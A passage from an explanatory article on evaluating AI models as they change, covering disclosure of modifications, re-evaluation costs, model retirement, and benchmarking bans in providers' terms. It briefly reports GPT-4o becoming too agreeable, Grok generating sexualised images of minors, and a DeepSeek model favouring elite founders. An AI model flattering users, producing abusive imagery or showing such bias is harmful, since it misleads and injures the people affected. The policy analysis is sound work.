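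California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, uses a similar phrase. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it requires developers to disclose any "substantial modification". Evaluators also need to know about smaller changes, since even one of these could move the 12.0% by several points.

Regulators have already faced a case in which the model version was unclear. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

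### Costs and loopholes

**Small research teams** may struggle to do all this. The repeated probes suggested earlier would increase the number of calls in the invented example by about a quarter, and someone must write and maintain the rerun script. Later monitoring can be very cheap if the API allows the one-token test by Chauvin and colleagues. It is harder to reduce the work of choosing good tests, and *Test Before You Deploy* lists test design, thresholds and computing requirements as open problems.

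**Providers sometimes need to act quickly.** When GPT-4o became too agreeable in April 2025, OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night. A rule requiring a full evaluation first would have left users with the faulty version longer. Abraham and Bucknall's duty for changed components avoids this delay if the provider can make the change and log it afterwards. The entry could be just a date and a new version label, which would help evaluators without explaining the fault to attackers. A patch that greatly changed the model's refusals would also trigger a re-evaluation, so a rule would need to specify whether the patch could go live before that was finished.

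Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist such rules because they raise compliance costs, expose providers to more audits and reduce their flexibility. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes and repeating tests, though they acknowledge that the risks aren't identical.

Anthropic says that it retires old models, which take up computing capacity, to make room for new ones, and admits that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping models public. The company has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Preserved weights would help a later evaluator only if Anthropic also kept the filters and serving setup, or at least a record of them. OpenAI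 says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to suit a small academic group.

**A model can meet a fixed requirement without the underlying problem being fixed.** In Facchini's comparison of two DeepSeek models, the funding gap between founders from elite and other universities, among those who received funding, shrank from 30,435 euros to 9,403 in the newer model. A rule that measured only this gap would have recorded a large improvement. But the newer model also favoured elite founders much more when choosing whom to fund, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for whichever tests trigger a duty. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

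Disclosure is also of little use if outsiders aren't allowed to check it. Cohere got the highest percentage on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, yet its terms prohibit using the service for benchmarking. Five other developers' terms don't mention benchmarking but ban competing uses in language that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

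Abraham and Bucknall therefore want a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or research. They suggest it could require evaluators to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition might exclude the auditors that employers hire to comply with laws such as New York's.
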